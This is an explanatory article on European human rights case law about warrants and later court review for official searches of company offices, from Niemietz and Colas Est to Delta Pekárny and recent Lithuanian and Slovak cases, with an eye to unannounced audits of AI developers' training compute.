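# Prior judicial authorisation for searches of business premises under European human rights law, and what it means for surprise compute audits

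## What European law protects at business premises, and what a warrant adds

Under European human rights law, officials can enter a company's offices unannounced and without a judge's prior approval, but only under certain conditions. The European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty that now binds 46 states, protects business premises against arbitrary intrusion by public authorities. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg (the "Strasbourg Court"), which applies the treaty, does not require prior judicial authorisation for every visit. Prior judicial authorisation, or a "warrant" for short, is a judge's approval of a search or inspection before it begins. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Strasbourg's Long Shadow*, a 2026 overview of competition inspections, a state may do without a warrant, but it must provide a more thorough court review afterwards.

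Much depends on what the officials do once they are inside. An inspection is a visit that the company has a legal duty to accept, in which officials ask for records, equipment or systems and examine them. In a search, officials look for things the occupier has not handed over, for example by opening cupboards, and use force if necessary. In practice the two can overlap.

These rules now matter for compute audits, in which an outside authority checks a developer's statements about its training compute. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train an AI model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU's AI Act uses a training compute threshold for some of its duties, so a regulator may want to know whether a developer has reported the figure correctly. Whether officials could lawfully arrive for an audit without notice depends on case law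 from disputes involving chemical companies, a wine merchant and a lawyer in Freiburg.

### Article 8 and its three tests

Article 8 of the Convention gives everyone a right to "respect for his private and family life, his home and his correspondence". A public authority may limit that right. Lawyers call any such act an interference, and the state has to justify it by passing three tests, which the Strasbourg Court takes in order:

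1. The interference must be "in accordance with the law".
2. It must pursue a legitimate aim from a closed list: national security, public safety, the country's economic well-being, the prevention of disorder or crime, the protection of health or morals, or the protection of other people's rights and freedoms.
3. It must be "necessary in a democratic society", which in practice means proportionate to the aim and subject to safeguards against abuse.

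A state that fails any one of them has breached Article 8.

A statute passes the first test only if it counts as "law" under the Strasbourg Court's settled case law. It must be accessible, so that the people it affects can find it, and foreseeable, so that they can work out, with a lawyer's help if need be, what officials may do to them and in what circumstances. It must also limit the officials' discretion. A provision that let an agency enter any office whenever it saw fit would be easy to find and understand, but it would probably fail because nothing in it would restrain the agency.

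The European Court of Human Rights has also treated judicial control as part of the requirement that an interference be "in accordance with the law". In *Kavečanský v. Slovakia* (2025), an investigator had ordered searches of a notary's office and other premises, and a prosecutor had approved them, under a general power in Slovak law. No judge had issued a warrant, and the notary could not obtain effective court review afterwards of either the order or how officers carried it out. The Court held that the interference was not "in accordance with the law". A state that provides neither a judicial warrant nor effective later review can therefore fail this first test, before the Court considers proportionality.

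The requirement of a legitimate aim seldom decides a case. Germany and France met it in every Strasbourg case described below, and most of the argument was about necessity. On that question, the European Court of Human Rights leaves states a margin of appreciation, meaning some latitude to judge what a situation calls for. This latitude is wider when a measure affects a company rather than an individual, but it has limits. In *Funke v. France* (1993), the Court read the permitted exceptions narrowly, required the state to show convincingly that they were needed, and looked for "adequate and effective safeguards against abuse" in both the legislation and the practice.

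### What a judge can do before the visit, and after it

A warrant requirement can stop an unjustified search before it happens, which later review cannot do. In January 1987 the European Commission, the EU's executive and competition enforcer, suspected the German chemical company Hoechst of fixing prices and delivery quotas for plastics with other producers. Hoechst refused to let the Commission's officials carry out their investigation. According to the Court of Justice's judgment in *Hoechst v Commission* (1989), Germany's Federal Cartel Office then asked a Frankfurt court for a search warrant, and the court refused on 12 February because nobody had given it any facts to justify the suspicion.

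Warrants also have weaknesses. The judge usually hears only the officials' side and cannot know in advance exactly where they will look. In the European Court of Human Rights case *Niemietz v. Germany* (1992), a Munich court had authorised a search of a Freiburg lawyer's office for "documents" that would reveal one man's identity, without limiting which documents. The searchers went through four filing cabinets of client data.

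In ex post judicial review, a court examines a search or inspection that has begun or ended to decide whether it was lawful, necessary and proportionate. The court can look at what the officials did, hear the company and, if national law gives it the power, order officials to return papers or destroy copies. The prospect of such an order may also make officials more careful. But the court cannot undo what investigators have already learned from a document. Steene (2016) complained in *Dawn Raids and Human Rights* that raided companies want their documents back and the copies destroyed, while the EU courts point them towards an action for damages that they will rarely win.

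A company that can contest a raid only by appealing against a fine may also wait years for a hearing, and if it is not fined, it never gets one. In Mr Niemietz's case, the Munich Regional Court declared his appeal against the warrant inadmissible because the search had already taken place.

The Strasbourg Court does not, in principle, rank scrutiny before a search above review afterwards. In the summer of 2026 its Grand Chamber, which hears the most important cases, ruled that Italy had breached Article 8 in a case where a parliamentary inquiry into the Mafia had searched the premises of a Masonic association and seized numerous documents, including members' personal data. ACA-Europe's *Flash News* (2026), a bulletin on the Court's case law, reports that a judicial authority or another impartial decision-making body must provide sufficient safeguards, through either scrutiny beforehand or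 review afterwards.

### Why officials want to arrive unannounced

The argument for surprise searches is that people with warning can hide or destroy evidence. In *Funke*, the French government defended its customs officers by arguing that exchange-control offences rarely leave physical traces apart from documents, which a guilty party can easily conceal or destroy. The Strasbourg Court accepted that states may need searches and seizures to obtain such evidence. Mr Niemietz told the Strasbourg institutions that he had managed to put aside in time the papers the police wanted, and that he had later destroyed them. The records of a training run are mostly computer files, which are even easier to delete or edit.

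A visit can have a warrant and still be a surprise, because a judge can approve it without telling the company. When France reformed its customs law in 1986 and 1989 to require a judge's order, the new rules had officers notify the occupier of the order at the time of the search. A warrant does require preparation, since officials need something to show the judge. This is fairly easy when they suspect a particular offence, but harder for a routine check, where by design they may suspect nothing. The Frankfurt court's first answer to the cartel office shows what can happen to an application without supporting facts.

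The *Hoechst* episode also shows the risk of seeking a warrant only after a company has refused. The Commission first called on 20 January 1987. The cartel office obtained a warrant at its second attempt, on 31 March, and the investigation took place on 2 and 3 April. Hoechst would have had more than ten weeks to destroy evidence if it had wanted to.

### Two courts and two texts

In matters of EU law, the highest court is the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, which applies the rights in the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union. The Charter binds the EU's institutions, and it binds member states when they implement EU law. Its Article 7 protects private life, home and communications in nearly the same words as Article 8 of the Convention. The Charter's own Article 8 protects personal data, so "Article 8" on its own here always means the Convention's.

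Under Article 52(3) of the Charter, a Charter right that corresponds to a Convention right has the same meaning and scope, though EU law may give more protection. Strasbourg judgments about offices therefore set a minimum level of protection under Article 7 of the Charter. Article 52(1) allows a Charter right to be limited only if the limit has a basis in law, pursues an objective of general interest, and is proportionate. These conditions resemble the Convention's three tests. Article 52(1) also forbids any limit that destroys the essence of the right.

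The link is one of content only. The Strasbourg Court can hear complaints only against parties to the Convention. All 27 EU member states are parties but the EU itself is not, as FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights, explains. If French or Czech officials search a company, it can take the state to Strasbourg once the national courts have rejected its case. If European Commission officials inspect a company, it must challenge the Commission in the EU's own courts. The Strasbourg Court has never directly reviewed the Commission's inspection powers, according to Wolters Kluwer's overview.

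The EU treaties oblige the EU to join the Convention, but it has not yet done so. In December 2014 the Court of Justice held that the first draft accession agreement was incompatible with the treaties. FRA counts eleven separate problems in that opinion. Negotiators agreed on most of a new draft in March 2023, and on 21 November 2025 the Commission asked the Court for an opinion (Eurojus, *Between lights and shadows*). The Court set its hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026. *Why the Court of Justice Should Say No Again to EU Accession* (Butler, 2026) argues that the Court should refuse again because accession would still let Strasbourg judges review EU foreign policy acts that the Court of Justice cannot review itself. That objection does not concern business premises, but while it blocks accession, the Strasbourg court cannot directly review Commission inspections.

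### From *Hoechst* to the French customs cases

The two courts started from very different positions. Hoechst argued before the Court of Justice that the Commission needed a judge's warrant before searching its offices. The Commission replied that a company could challenge the inspection decision in Luxembourg and ask for its suspension, which protected it as well as a warrant would. In its 1989 judgment, the Court of Justice recognised a right to the inviolability of the home for private dwellings only, reasoning that national laws differed too much to support such a right for companies. It added that Article 8 concerned personal freedom and did not extend to business premises, but noted that the Strasbourg Court had not yet ruled on the subject.

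In Hoechst, the Court of Justice still recognised a general principle of protection against arbitrary or disproportionate intervention, which covers companies too, and it limited what the Commission may do according to whether the company cooperates. If the company cooperates, even under a binding order, officials may enter the rooms they choose and have documents and the contents of furniture shown to them, but they may not use force or search without the management's permission. If the company resists, officials need the help of national authorities and must respect the guarantees of national law, including a warrant where national law demands one. The national judge may check that the Commission's decision is authentic and that the coercion is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but the Commission decides whether the investigation is needed, subject to review by the Court of Justice. Hoechst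 had to pay 1,000 ecus (the unit of account before the euro) for each day it refused, 55,000 in all.

Three years later the Strasbourg Court filled the gap in *Niemietz*. The case began with an insulting fax to a Bavarian judge, signed "Klaus Wegner", possibly a false name. Prosecutors hoped to identify the sender from papers in Mr Niemietz's law office, because a local political group with which he was involved had its post delivered there. Germany argued that Article 8 did not cover professional premises. The Court unanimously disagreed. It reasoned that most people form many of their relationships with the outside world at work, and that professional and private activities are often impossible to separate, particularly for a lawyer. It also noted that the French text of the Convention uses "domicile", a broader word than "home", which can include a professional person's office.

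The Court then added that a state's entitlement to interfere "might well be more far-reaching" where business premises or activities are involved. The wider margin that states have in cases involving companies comes from this statement.

Germany still lost, which shows that a warrant does not guarantee that a search complies with Article 8. The search had a legal basis and a proper aim, and a judge had approved it. But the warrant was too broad, German law provided no special safeguard for searches of lawyers' offices, such as an independent observer, and the searchers had intruded on professional secrecy to a degree disproportionate to the offence.

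The Court of Justice expressly abandoned its *Hoechst* reading of Article 8 only in 2002, in *Roquette Frères*, as the German case study *Der Fall Roquette Frères* explains. By then the Strasbourg Court had extended Article 8 to companies themselves.

On 25 February 1993 the European Court of Human Rights decided three cases about searches by French customs officers, who at the time needed no warrant. Officers searched the house of Mr Funke, a sales representative, for foreign bank records but never prosecuted him for an exchange-control offence. In *Crémieux v. France* (1993), which concerned the head of a wholesale wine firm, the Court counted 83 customs operations over three years, including interviews and raids on the firm's head office and on private homes. In *Miailhe v. France (No. 1)* (1993), officers spent two days at the Bordeaux premises that housed a businessman's companies and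 removed nearly 15,000 unsorted documents in eight cardboard boxes. They later returned several thousand as irrelevant, and the Court called the seizures "wholesale" and "indiscriminate".

France pointed to its other safeguards: the rank of the officers, the presence of a senior police officer, limits on search hours, and respect for professional secrecy. It also argued that Article 8 did not require a judge's advance approval. The Court found a breach in all three cases, by eight votes to one. The customs authorities alone decided whether to search, how often, for how long and on what scale. "Above all", with no judicial warrant required, the legal limits on them were "too lax and full of loopholes".

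In that phrase, the Court said only that these safeguards were too weak without a warrant. It did not say that every search needs one, and it left open whether better safeguards could make up for its absence. The point was also close. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before they reached the Court, had found no breach of Article 8 in any of the three cases, and in *Funke* only by its president's casting vote.

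*Funke* is also relevant to inspections that depend on the company's own cooperation. Customs had Mr Funke convicted for not handing over bank statements they believed existed. The Court held that this violated his right to remain silent and not to incriminate himself, which is part of the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the Convention. A duty to produce records can therefore raise a separate problem under Article 6 once the authorities are pursuing someone for an offence.

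All the applicants in these cases were individuals, even where officers had emptied company offices. In *Miailhe*, the Court found it unnecessary to decide whether the companies' premises counted as a "home" and relied instead on the family's private life and correspondence.

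## Colas Est v France (2002): companies gain protection for their offices

In *Société Colas Est and Others v. France* (2002), nine years after *Miailhe*, the European Court of Human Rights decided that a company can itself claim protection for its offices. Three road-building companies had brought the case over raids in 1985.

### The raids and the French courts

A trade association had complained that large construction firms were breaking the law. In October 1985 the head of France's National Investigations Office sent officials a plan to investigate how roadworks firms bid for local contracts, with a list of companies to inspect in seventeen *départements*. On 19 November inspectors raided 56 companies at the same time, without their managers' permission, and seized several thousand documents. They made further inquiries in October 1986 to obtain statements.

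The inspectors acted under an ordinance of 30 June 1945, which let them demand and seize documents "of any kind" that might help their work, whoever held them. It also gave them unrestricted access to offices, warehouses and most other premises except homes. They did not need a judge's approval. In 1983 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, had held that judges must have a role when tax officials search private places. Legal commentators concluded that the 1945 powers were unconstitutional too, but the government did not replace them until December 1986, when new rules required a judge's order for a search.

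Some of the documents concerned contracts that were not on the investigators' list. They contained evidence of unlawful agreements, and in 1989 the Competition Council fined the three companies, Colas Est, Colas Sud-Ouest and Sacer, a total of 22 million francs. After a first round of appeals about how to calculate the fines, the companies raised Article 8 before the Paris Court of Appeal. In April 1994 a senior competition official, writing on the economics minister's behalf, conceded that under the Convention a judge should have authorised the inspections in advance, and that the seizures had gone beyond the purpose of the inspections.

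The Court of Appeal rejected the Article 8 argument anyway. It reasoned that the inspectors had used a right to inspect documents, "reinforced by a power of seizure", so no search had taken place and there was no interference to justify. It set the fines at 14 million francs. In 1996 the Court of Cassation, France's highest ordinary court, agreed that there had been no searches or coercive measures.

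### How "home" came to include a company's office

Before the Strasbourg Court, the French government dropped this position and accepted that the raids had interfered with the companies' right to respect for their home. It argued that a public limited company had a weaker claim to that right than a person did.

The Court started from its principle that the Convention is a "living instrument", which judges must interpret in the light of present-day conditions. It then relied on earlier decisions. In *Niemietz* it had read "domicile", the French text's word for "home", to include a professional's office. In *Chappell v. the United Kingdom* (1989) it had applied Article 8 to a man's home that was also his company's registered office. In *Comingersoll v. Portugal* (2000) it had held that a company could receive compensation for harm other than financial loss. In paragraph 41 of *Colas Est*, the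 Court concluded that "the time has come" to read Article 8 as including, "in certain circumstances", a right to respect for a company's registered office, branches or other business premises.

The Court's reasoning is thin. Emberland (2003) pointed out in *Protection Against Unwarranted Searches and Seizures of Corporate Premises Under Article 8* that the Court did not explain what had changed in Europe since 1950. It did not find, for example, that businesses now faced more intrusive regulation. The only development it cited was in its own case law, where each extension of a right to companies supported the next. Emberland called this a "snowball effect" and thought the Court could legitimately have decided either way.

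The two sides also disagreed about whether the raids were inspections or searches. The companies argued that the distinction meant little in practice, because inspectors who met resistance could switch from one power to the other at any moment, so every request for documents carried the threat of a search. The European Court of Human Rights found it unnecessary to settle this point. It held that the way the inspectors carried out the raids made them intrusions into the companies' "homes". A state therefore cannot avoid Article 8 by calling a visit an inspection, as the French courts had tried to do.

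### What the Court counted against France

France passed the first two tests of Article 8 easily. The 1945 ordinance provided a basis in law, and the search for evidence of illegal agreements served the country's economic well-being and the prevention of crime. The Court also accepted much of the government's case on necessity, agreeing in paragraph 48 that the need to stop companies from hiding or destroying evidence justified interference on this scale. But French law and practice had to provide the safeguards against abuse that *Funke* had required, and the Court found in paragraph 49 that they did not.

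The Court held unanimously that the raids were not strictly proportionate to their aims, for three reasons. The authorities had very wide powers, and they alone decided whether inspections were worthwhile and set their number, length and scale. No judge had issued a warrant, and no senior police officer was present.

The companies also complained that inspectors had taken employees' handwritten notes and diary extracts, and that nobody had made a complete inventory of the documents, which filled several cubic metres. The Court did not rely on either point, so the judgment offers little guidance on what officials may copy or how they must record it.

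### Did the judgment make warrants compulsory?

Many lawyers have read it that way. Emberland wrote that the Convention now required authorities to seek a warrant "regularly" before searching companies suspected of anticompetitive conduct. The argument for this view is good. A warrant would have protected the companies more than any other safeguard that France lacked, because a judge could have questioned both the need for the raids and their scale.

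The judgment supports a narrower reading. The Court listed the missing warrant alongside the other defects and based its conclusion on all of them together, without holding that the lack of a warrant would have been enough on its own. It introduced the point with "Moreover", whereas in *Funke* it had written "Above all". It also declined to comment on the 1986 reforms, so it did not hold that a judge's order was the remedy France had needed.

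A general warrant rule would also have affected several other countries. Emberland noted that in 1999 Italy, Austria, Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden did not require prior judicial authorisation for competition searches either. The Court would probably have said so clearly if it had meant to condemn all those systems.

The judgment also left open whether strong review afterwards could have made the raids compatible with Article 8. France had argued that its courts' later review was "effective and genuine". The companies replied that they had had no specific remedy at the time and could challenge the raids only in the proceedings over the fines, many years later. The Court recorded the government's argument but did not answer it. The case would have been a poor test of the question anyway, because the Paris Court of Appeal rejected the Article 8 complaint more than eight years after the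 raids and, having found no interference, never considered whether they were proportionate.

The Strasbourg Court returned to this question in *Delta Pekárny* in 2014. EU lawyers did not treat *Colas Est* as decisive either. According to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *European Commission dawn raids* (2015), Advocate General Wahl, an adviser to the Court of Justice, rejected the argument in *Deutsche Bahn* that European Commission inspections needed prior judicial authorisation, noting that courts could review the inspections afterwards.

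### How much less protection a company gets

The Court did not explain which "certain circumstances" bring a company's premises under Article 8. Emberland inferred that they must include large raids like those of 1985, but it is unclear whether they include a brief visit by two officials who ask to see one set of records.

The Court was just as guarded about the level of protection. It held that the raids were disproportionate "even supposing" that states may go further in interfering with company premises. The Court assumed the government's point for the sake of argument, because France would lose either way. The Court's Registry was less careful in its information note on *Société Colas Est and Others v. France* (2002), where it wrote that the judges reached their conclusion "while accepting" that the right to interfere might be more extensive for companies. The note does not bind the Court.

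Emberland described the Court's position as "evasive" but thought the Court was willing to give companies less protection. In *Roquette Frères*, decided six months after *Colas Est*, the Court of Justice cited that judgment and said more directly that the power to interfere may go further for business premises.

The Strasbourg Court gave no reasons for such a difference, so Emberland suggested two: a company's office is further from the individual's private sphere, which Article 8 mainly protects, and states have a legitimate need to supervise economic activity. The Court had already given states more latitude over commercial speech than over other kinds of expression.

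Emberland found a similar pattern in the United States. In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a routine fire inspection of a locked commercial warehouse, but in later cases it exempted closely regulated trades such as liquor and firearms sales. *Colas Est* contains no comparable rule for regulated industries. Officials already suspected the companies in that case of wrongdoing, so the judgment did not settle how much protection a company has against a routine check.

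### What the companies won, and how France complied

The companies asked the European Court of Human Rights to make France refund their fines, arguing that they would not have been fined without the documents seized in breach of Article 8. The government replied that a lawful raid might have produced the same evidence. The Court said it could not speculate about that. It awarded each company €5,000 for non-financial harm, plus some of its legal costs, but the fines, worth about €2.1 million, stood.

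The Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments of the Council of Europe's member states, supervises how states carry out Strasbourg judgments. Its resolution *Case of Société Colas Est and Others against France* (2005) records only one general measure reported by France, which was sending the judgment to the authorities directly concerned. France had paid the companies on 25 October 2002, slightly late, and they waived the small amount of interest due. The Committee then closed the case without recording any change in the law, presumably because France had repealed the 1945 ordinance in 1986.

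### Should companies have this right at all?

Emberland welcomed the extension of Article 8 to companies. On this view, the Convention works partly like a constitution, protecting private activity in general, including business activity, against arbitrary public power. There is some support for this in the text: Article 34 lets any "person, non-governmental organisation or group of individuals" bring a complaint, and the Convention's first protocol expressly gives legal persons a right to property. Emberland also cited an argument from German constitutional law that it would be discriminatory to protect a sole trader's premises but not the same business's premises once its owner had turned it into a limited company.

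Scolnicov (2022) replies most directly, arguing in *Lifelike and lifeless in law* that human rights rest on the inherent worth of human beings. A company has no such worth, because people create it as a means to an end. Privacy in particular protects physical and psychological integrity, which a company does not have, so Scolnicov thinks the Court was wrong to extend Article 8 in *Colas Est*. Benefits to society, such as upholding the rule of law, are not enough to create a human right, though they can strengthen the case for it.

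Scolnicov also warns that companies will use these rights against the people regulation protects. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a US company relied on the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, to resist warrantless inspections for safety hazards. The employees those inspections were meant to protect had no part in the case.

That danger depends on how strong the right is. In *Colas Est* it was fairly weak. The Court objected to the lack of safeguards, but it accepted that large surprise raids could be justified and left the fines in place. A regulator whose statute had adequate safeguards could have raided the same companies and collected the same evidence.

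Courts can also protect companies without treating them as if they were people. In *Corporate Human Rights Claims Under the ECHR*, Isiksel (2019) proposes that courts treat rights as standards of treatment that public bodies owe to those under their power, and ask whether there is good reason to extend a particular standard to a given kind of organisation. But Isiksel shares some of Scolnicov's concern, and warns that upholding companies' claims for the sake of the rule of law may increase corporate power.

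Denying companies any rights of their own may not avoid that problem. Kulick (2020), in *Corporate Human Rights?*, argues that this approach leads, counter-intuitively, to almost unlimited rights for companies. This could happen if a court treats a company's claim as a claim by the people behind it, because the court would then have little reason to give it less weight than their own claims.

Scolnicov does accept that a company may rely on rights derived from those of individuals where this is the only way to protect them. The handwritten notes and diary extracts that inspectors took in 1985 belonged to employees, who have Article 8 rights of their own. Even if companies lost their protection, officials would still have to justify copying such material.

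## Delta Pekárny v Czech Republic (2014): later court review in place of a warrant

*Colas Est* left open whether a court could make up for a missing warrant by reviewing a raid afterwards. In *Delta Pekárny v. the Czech Republic*, decided on 2 October 2014, the Strasbourg Court held that it could, as long as the review was thorough enough. The Czech courts' review did not meet that standard, so the Czech Republic lost by four votes to three.

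### An inspection on the authority's own signature

On 19 November 2003 the Czech competition authority, the Office for the Protection of Competition, opened proceedings against the bakery company Delta Pekárny and two competitors. It suspected them of coordinating the prices of bread and other baked goods. Its officials arrived at Delta's offices in Prague and Brno the same day, without warning.

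The officials brought two documents, which Turno and Wardęga (2015) describe in a Polish case note, *Uprzednia i następcza kontrola aktów upoważaniających organ ochrony konkurencji do przeprowadzenia niezapowiedzianej kontroli*. One was a notice signed by the Office's own director. It identified the rule Delta had allegedly broken and outlined the suspected conduct. The other was an authorisation that contained only the inspectors' names. Neither gave the facts behind the suspicion. The officials first explained the purpose of the visit in writing in the record they drew up afterwards.

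Czech law required Delta to accept the inspection. Officials could enter its premises and examine and copy its business records, but could not seize originals. They asked for employees' emails and copied some. Delta's representatives withheld others as private and refused to show three internal messages, and one employee took back two documents the officials had already copied. The Office fined Delta 300,000 koruna (about €11,500), the maximum for obstruction.

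The law firm Gibson Dunn (2014) recounts the long dispute over this fine. The Brno Regional Court annulled it in April 2006 because the Office had not set out the facts properly. The Office imposed it again, this time arguing that documents on business premises can be presumed to be business documents, and the court upheld it in September 2007. The judges compared the Czech procedure to the European Commission's, which the Court of Justice had accepted in *Hoechst*, and said Delta could contest the inspection when it appealed against the final decision on the cartel. Delta replied that the inspection took place before the Czech Republic joined the EU, and relied on *Colas Est* instead. The Supreme Administrative Court rejected its appeal in May 2009, pointing to a separate action under Article 82 of the code of administrative justice against unlawful interference by public bodies.

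The Czech Constitutional Court dismissed Delta's complaint on 26 August 2010. Less than three months earlier, in *Searches of other Premises and Land* (2010), it had objected that police searches of premises other than homes in criminal investigations escaped any immediate judicial review. From that year, Czech law required a court's permission for those searches. Delta argued in Strasbourg that the stricter rule for criminal investigations was discriminatory. The Strasbourg Court rejected the argument because the requirement had not existed in 2003.

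### What the Court asked

The Court first accepted that the inspection had interfered with Delta's "home" and correspondence. The government objected that the company could not rely on its employees' privacy because none of them had brought a complaint. According to an April 2015 summary of the judgment by the Czech Ministry of Justice's government agent, the Court took the employees' private correspondence into account as one aspect of the company's own complaint.

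The inspection had a basis in law and served the country's economic well-being, so the case turned on whether it was necessary. States have a wider margin of appreciation when they inspect companies, but the Court said it had to be particularly vigilant where national law allowed officials to act without a judge. It then considered the following questions:

1. **Had a judge authorised the visit?** No. The Office had decided for itself, and Delta could not bring a separate appeal against that decision.
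2. **Did the officials have reasonable grounds for suspicion?** The Court did not hold that the suspicion was unfounded. But the notice gave no facts or evidence for it, and nobody independent had checked it before the visit.
3. **Was the scope limited, and did the officials say what they expected to find?** The notice described the subject of the proceedings in general terms, and neither document specified which records the officials wanted.
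4. **Did a court later examine the inspection?** The Czech courts had examined parts of it, but had never looked at the facts that led the Office to inspect.

The Court decided the case on whether there had been effective judicial review after the inspection. It held that only such review could make up for the lack of a warrant. A national court must examine both the decision to inspect and how officials carried out the inspection, on the facts as well as the law. If it finds fault, the company must be able to obtain suitable redress. The Court considered this review especially important for Delta because the officials had not told the company in advance which documents they were looking for.

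Turno and Wardęga add that the Court used the French words for "inspection" and "search" almost interchangeably. They conclude that the same standard of review applies whatever national law calls the visit. This fits *Colas Est*, where the Court also did not treat the label as decisive.

### Why an appeal against the refusal fine was not enough

The action that the Supreme Administrative Court had recommended would have failed. The Strasbourg Court agreed that it seemed the most suitable remedy, but the rules then in force allowed a company to use it only while the interference continued or threatened to recur. Czech case law also barred the action for anyone who could appeal against a formal decision instead.

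That left Delta's appeals against the refusal fine and the cartel decision. In the appeal against the fine, the judges examined what powers the officials had and whether they had stayed within them. Their findings were relevant to whether Delta had to hand over its emails, but could not establish whether the Office had good reason to inspect, or whether the inspection was too long or too broad. A company that cooperated fully could not have brought this appeal, because it would have had no fine to contest.

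Court review in the cartel proceedings did not make up for the missing warrant. The Brno court had held that the Office's suspicion of contacts between the competitors justified the inspection, since only evidence from an inspection could prove such contacts. The Strasbourg Court found this insufficient. Under the Brno court's reasoning, almost any suspicion of a secret cartel would justify an inspection, and the judge would never need to examine the basis for the suspicion. Even if a judge had found the inspection unlawful, Delta could not have obtained suitable redress in either set of proceedings.

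Delta's representatives were present during the inspection, and the officials took only copies and had a duty of confidentiality. The Court weighed these safeguards against the lack of a warrant, effective later review, and rules on destroying the copies. It held that the safeguards were too weak to prevent abuse, and awarded Delta €5,000.

Delta also argued that the refusal fine had punished it for defending its rights and had therefore breached its right to property. The Court rejected this complaint because the fine had a legal basis and was tiny compared with Delta's turnover. A company that obstructs an inspection it believes breaches Article 8 therefore takes a risk, because it may have no separate claim over the fine even if it is right about the inspection.

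### The three dissenting judges

The dissenters accepted that later court review could replace a warrant, and thought Delta had received such a review. They said the courts that dealt with the refusal fine had to some extent examined the inspection's legal basis, aim and proportionality, and had given adequate reasons for rejecting Delta's argument about the missing warrant. They considered Delta's complaint purely theoretical because it had never given those courts a specific reason to think that the Office's suspicion was unfounded or the inspection unnecessary. Delta could also still contest the evidence in the ongoing cartel proceedings. The dissenters also thought that courts reviewing administrative inspections did not have to meet the same demands as criminal courts.

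The point about Delta's own arguments is serious, because a court can hardly be expected to investigate objections that nobody raises, and Delta had mostly argued that it was entitled to a warrant. But the notice had not told Delta what the suspicion was based on, which made it hard to dispute. The majority's approach puts more of the burden on the state, which seems fairer when only the authority knows why it chose to inspect.

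### How widely states required a judge's approval

*No More Dawn Raids in the Czech Republic*, a Wolters Kluwer blog post from November 2014, reports that, according to the judgment, only 14 EU member states (of 28 at the time) required prior court approval for such raids. Turno and Wardęga give the same number but cite the post, so both rest on one reading of the judgment. The figure is also more than a decade old and covers only competition raids.

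Turno and Wardęga correctly read the judgment to mean that an inspection without a warrant does not automatically breach the Convention, but that compliance then depends entirely on the later review. Some lawyers wrongly thought the Court had imposed a general warrant rule. The law firm Noerr made this mistake in the title of a note published eight days after the judgment, *ECHR ruled that dawn raids need to be ordered by a court* (2014).

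### What happened in the Czech Republic

The Czech authority stopped its raids within weeks, before the judgment was final. The Wolters Kluwer post said the safest option was probably a new law requiring a judge's approval, but expected this to mean about a year without raids.

Parliament did not pass one. On 18 March 2015 the Office announced that it would resume dawn raids under the existing law. As Braun (2015) explains in *The Prohibition on Dawn Raids in the Czech Republic has Ended*, the Office argued that it did not need a warrant if the Czech courts provided effective review afterwards, an alternative that the Strasbourg Court had left open.

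According to KSB (2016), the law firm that represented Delta, the Constitutional Court had dismissed the company's complaint in 2010 but followed the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in February 2016 and quashed the administrative courts' decisions. The courts then had to examine the inspection again.

Delta lost in the end, when the Supreme Administrative Court upheld fines of 52.8 million koruna for the three bakery companies and confirmed that the raids had been lawful, according to Mondaq's *Czech courts definitively upheld fines for the bakery cartel*. This was more than 15 years after the cartel. As in *Colas Est*, winning in Strasbourg did not free the company from its fine. Delta gained a proper court review of the inspection, but such a review may well find the inspection lawful.

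### A warrant and later review: Latvia and Lithuania

Two later competition cases concerned inspections that a judge had approved. In January 2014 Latvia's competition authority asked a Riga court for permission to search a shipping company's premises. Its officials seized large amounts of documents and electronic files. In *Naumenko and SIA Rix Shipping v. Latvia* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights found no breach of Article 8. The officials had broad discretion, but the Court held that the judge's authorisation, the company's access to court review afterwards and other safeguards in Latvian law were enough to counterbalance it, even with so much material seized.

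In *UAB Kesko Senukai Lithuania v. Lithuania* (2023), a court had authorised the inspection in advance, but no court reviewed it afterwards. Lithuania's Competition Council suspected producers and retailers of building materials and household goods of fixing prices, and asked a Vilnius court to authorise inspections of five companies. The court authorised four, including one of the retailer Kesko Senukai. On 6 June 2018, eight officials inspected the company's head office in Kaunas. They examined one mobile phone and five employees' computers, and copied more than 250 gigabytes of data.

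Kesko Senukai complained that the officials had copied whole mailboxes indiscriminately. By its count, they took more than 725,400 emails, of which about 31,300 appeared to relate to the companies under investigation. It also said its employees could not phone a lawyer for about the first hour. The Council replied that searching by company name would have missed evidence, because cartel members sometimes use code words. When the company asked for irrelevant data back, the Council gave it seven days to specify which information was unnecessary and supply keywords to find it. The company said this was impossible with so much material.

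This was a dispute for a court to settle, and even the Council, in its decision rejecting the company's complaint, stated that the company could appeal to one. But the Lithuanian courts refused to review the inspection. The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a breach of Article 8, according to its press release on the judgment, *Lack of judicial inspection of search of company office infringed rights* (2023).

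A warrant without later review was therefore insufficient in *Kesko Senukai*. The judge had approved the inspection a week before it took place and could not have assessed how officials would select the emails they copied. The Court again set no general rule. It said that Article 8 does not require later review in every such case, and treated the availability of review as one of the elements it may consider. Later review probably matters more when officials copy data on a large scale, since most of what can go wrong happens after the judge has signed the warrant.

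### Neither warrant nor review: two Slovak cases

In April 2025 the Court applied the same rule to police searches of professionals' offices in Slovakia. A prosecutor investigating corruption in the judiciary had ordered officers to secure data from the devices of a lawyer, Mr Kulák. The Court accepted the government's account that the officers went to his home, where his firm was registered, and learned that the office was elsewhere. They searched the office the same morning without a warrant, under an exception for urgent cases.

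In *Kulák v. Slovakia* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights found a breach even though Mr Kulák, a defence lawyer, an independent observer, a computer expert and a representative of the Slovak Bar Association all attended the search. The Court called the bar representative's presence "purely symbolic and formal", because Slovak law gave that person no power to intervene. The officers took the whole work computer and kept it for almost 15 months, and the expert who analysed it went beyond the keywords in the prosecutor's order. Mr Kulák had asked the officers to take the computer intact, but the Court considered this irrelevant because the state has to set strict limits on searches of law firms.

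In *Kavečanský*, the case of the notary's office, police also searched the notary's home, for which they needed and obtained a judge's warrant. They searched the office on the investigator's own order, which was similarly worded and fairly specific, naming financial records from a 13-month period, cash and the computer equipment used for transfers. That was not enough for the European Court of Human Rights, which observed that the law left it to the investigating authorities alone to assess whether a search was necessary and how far it should go.

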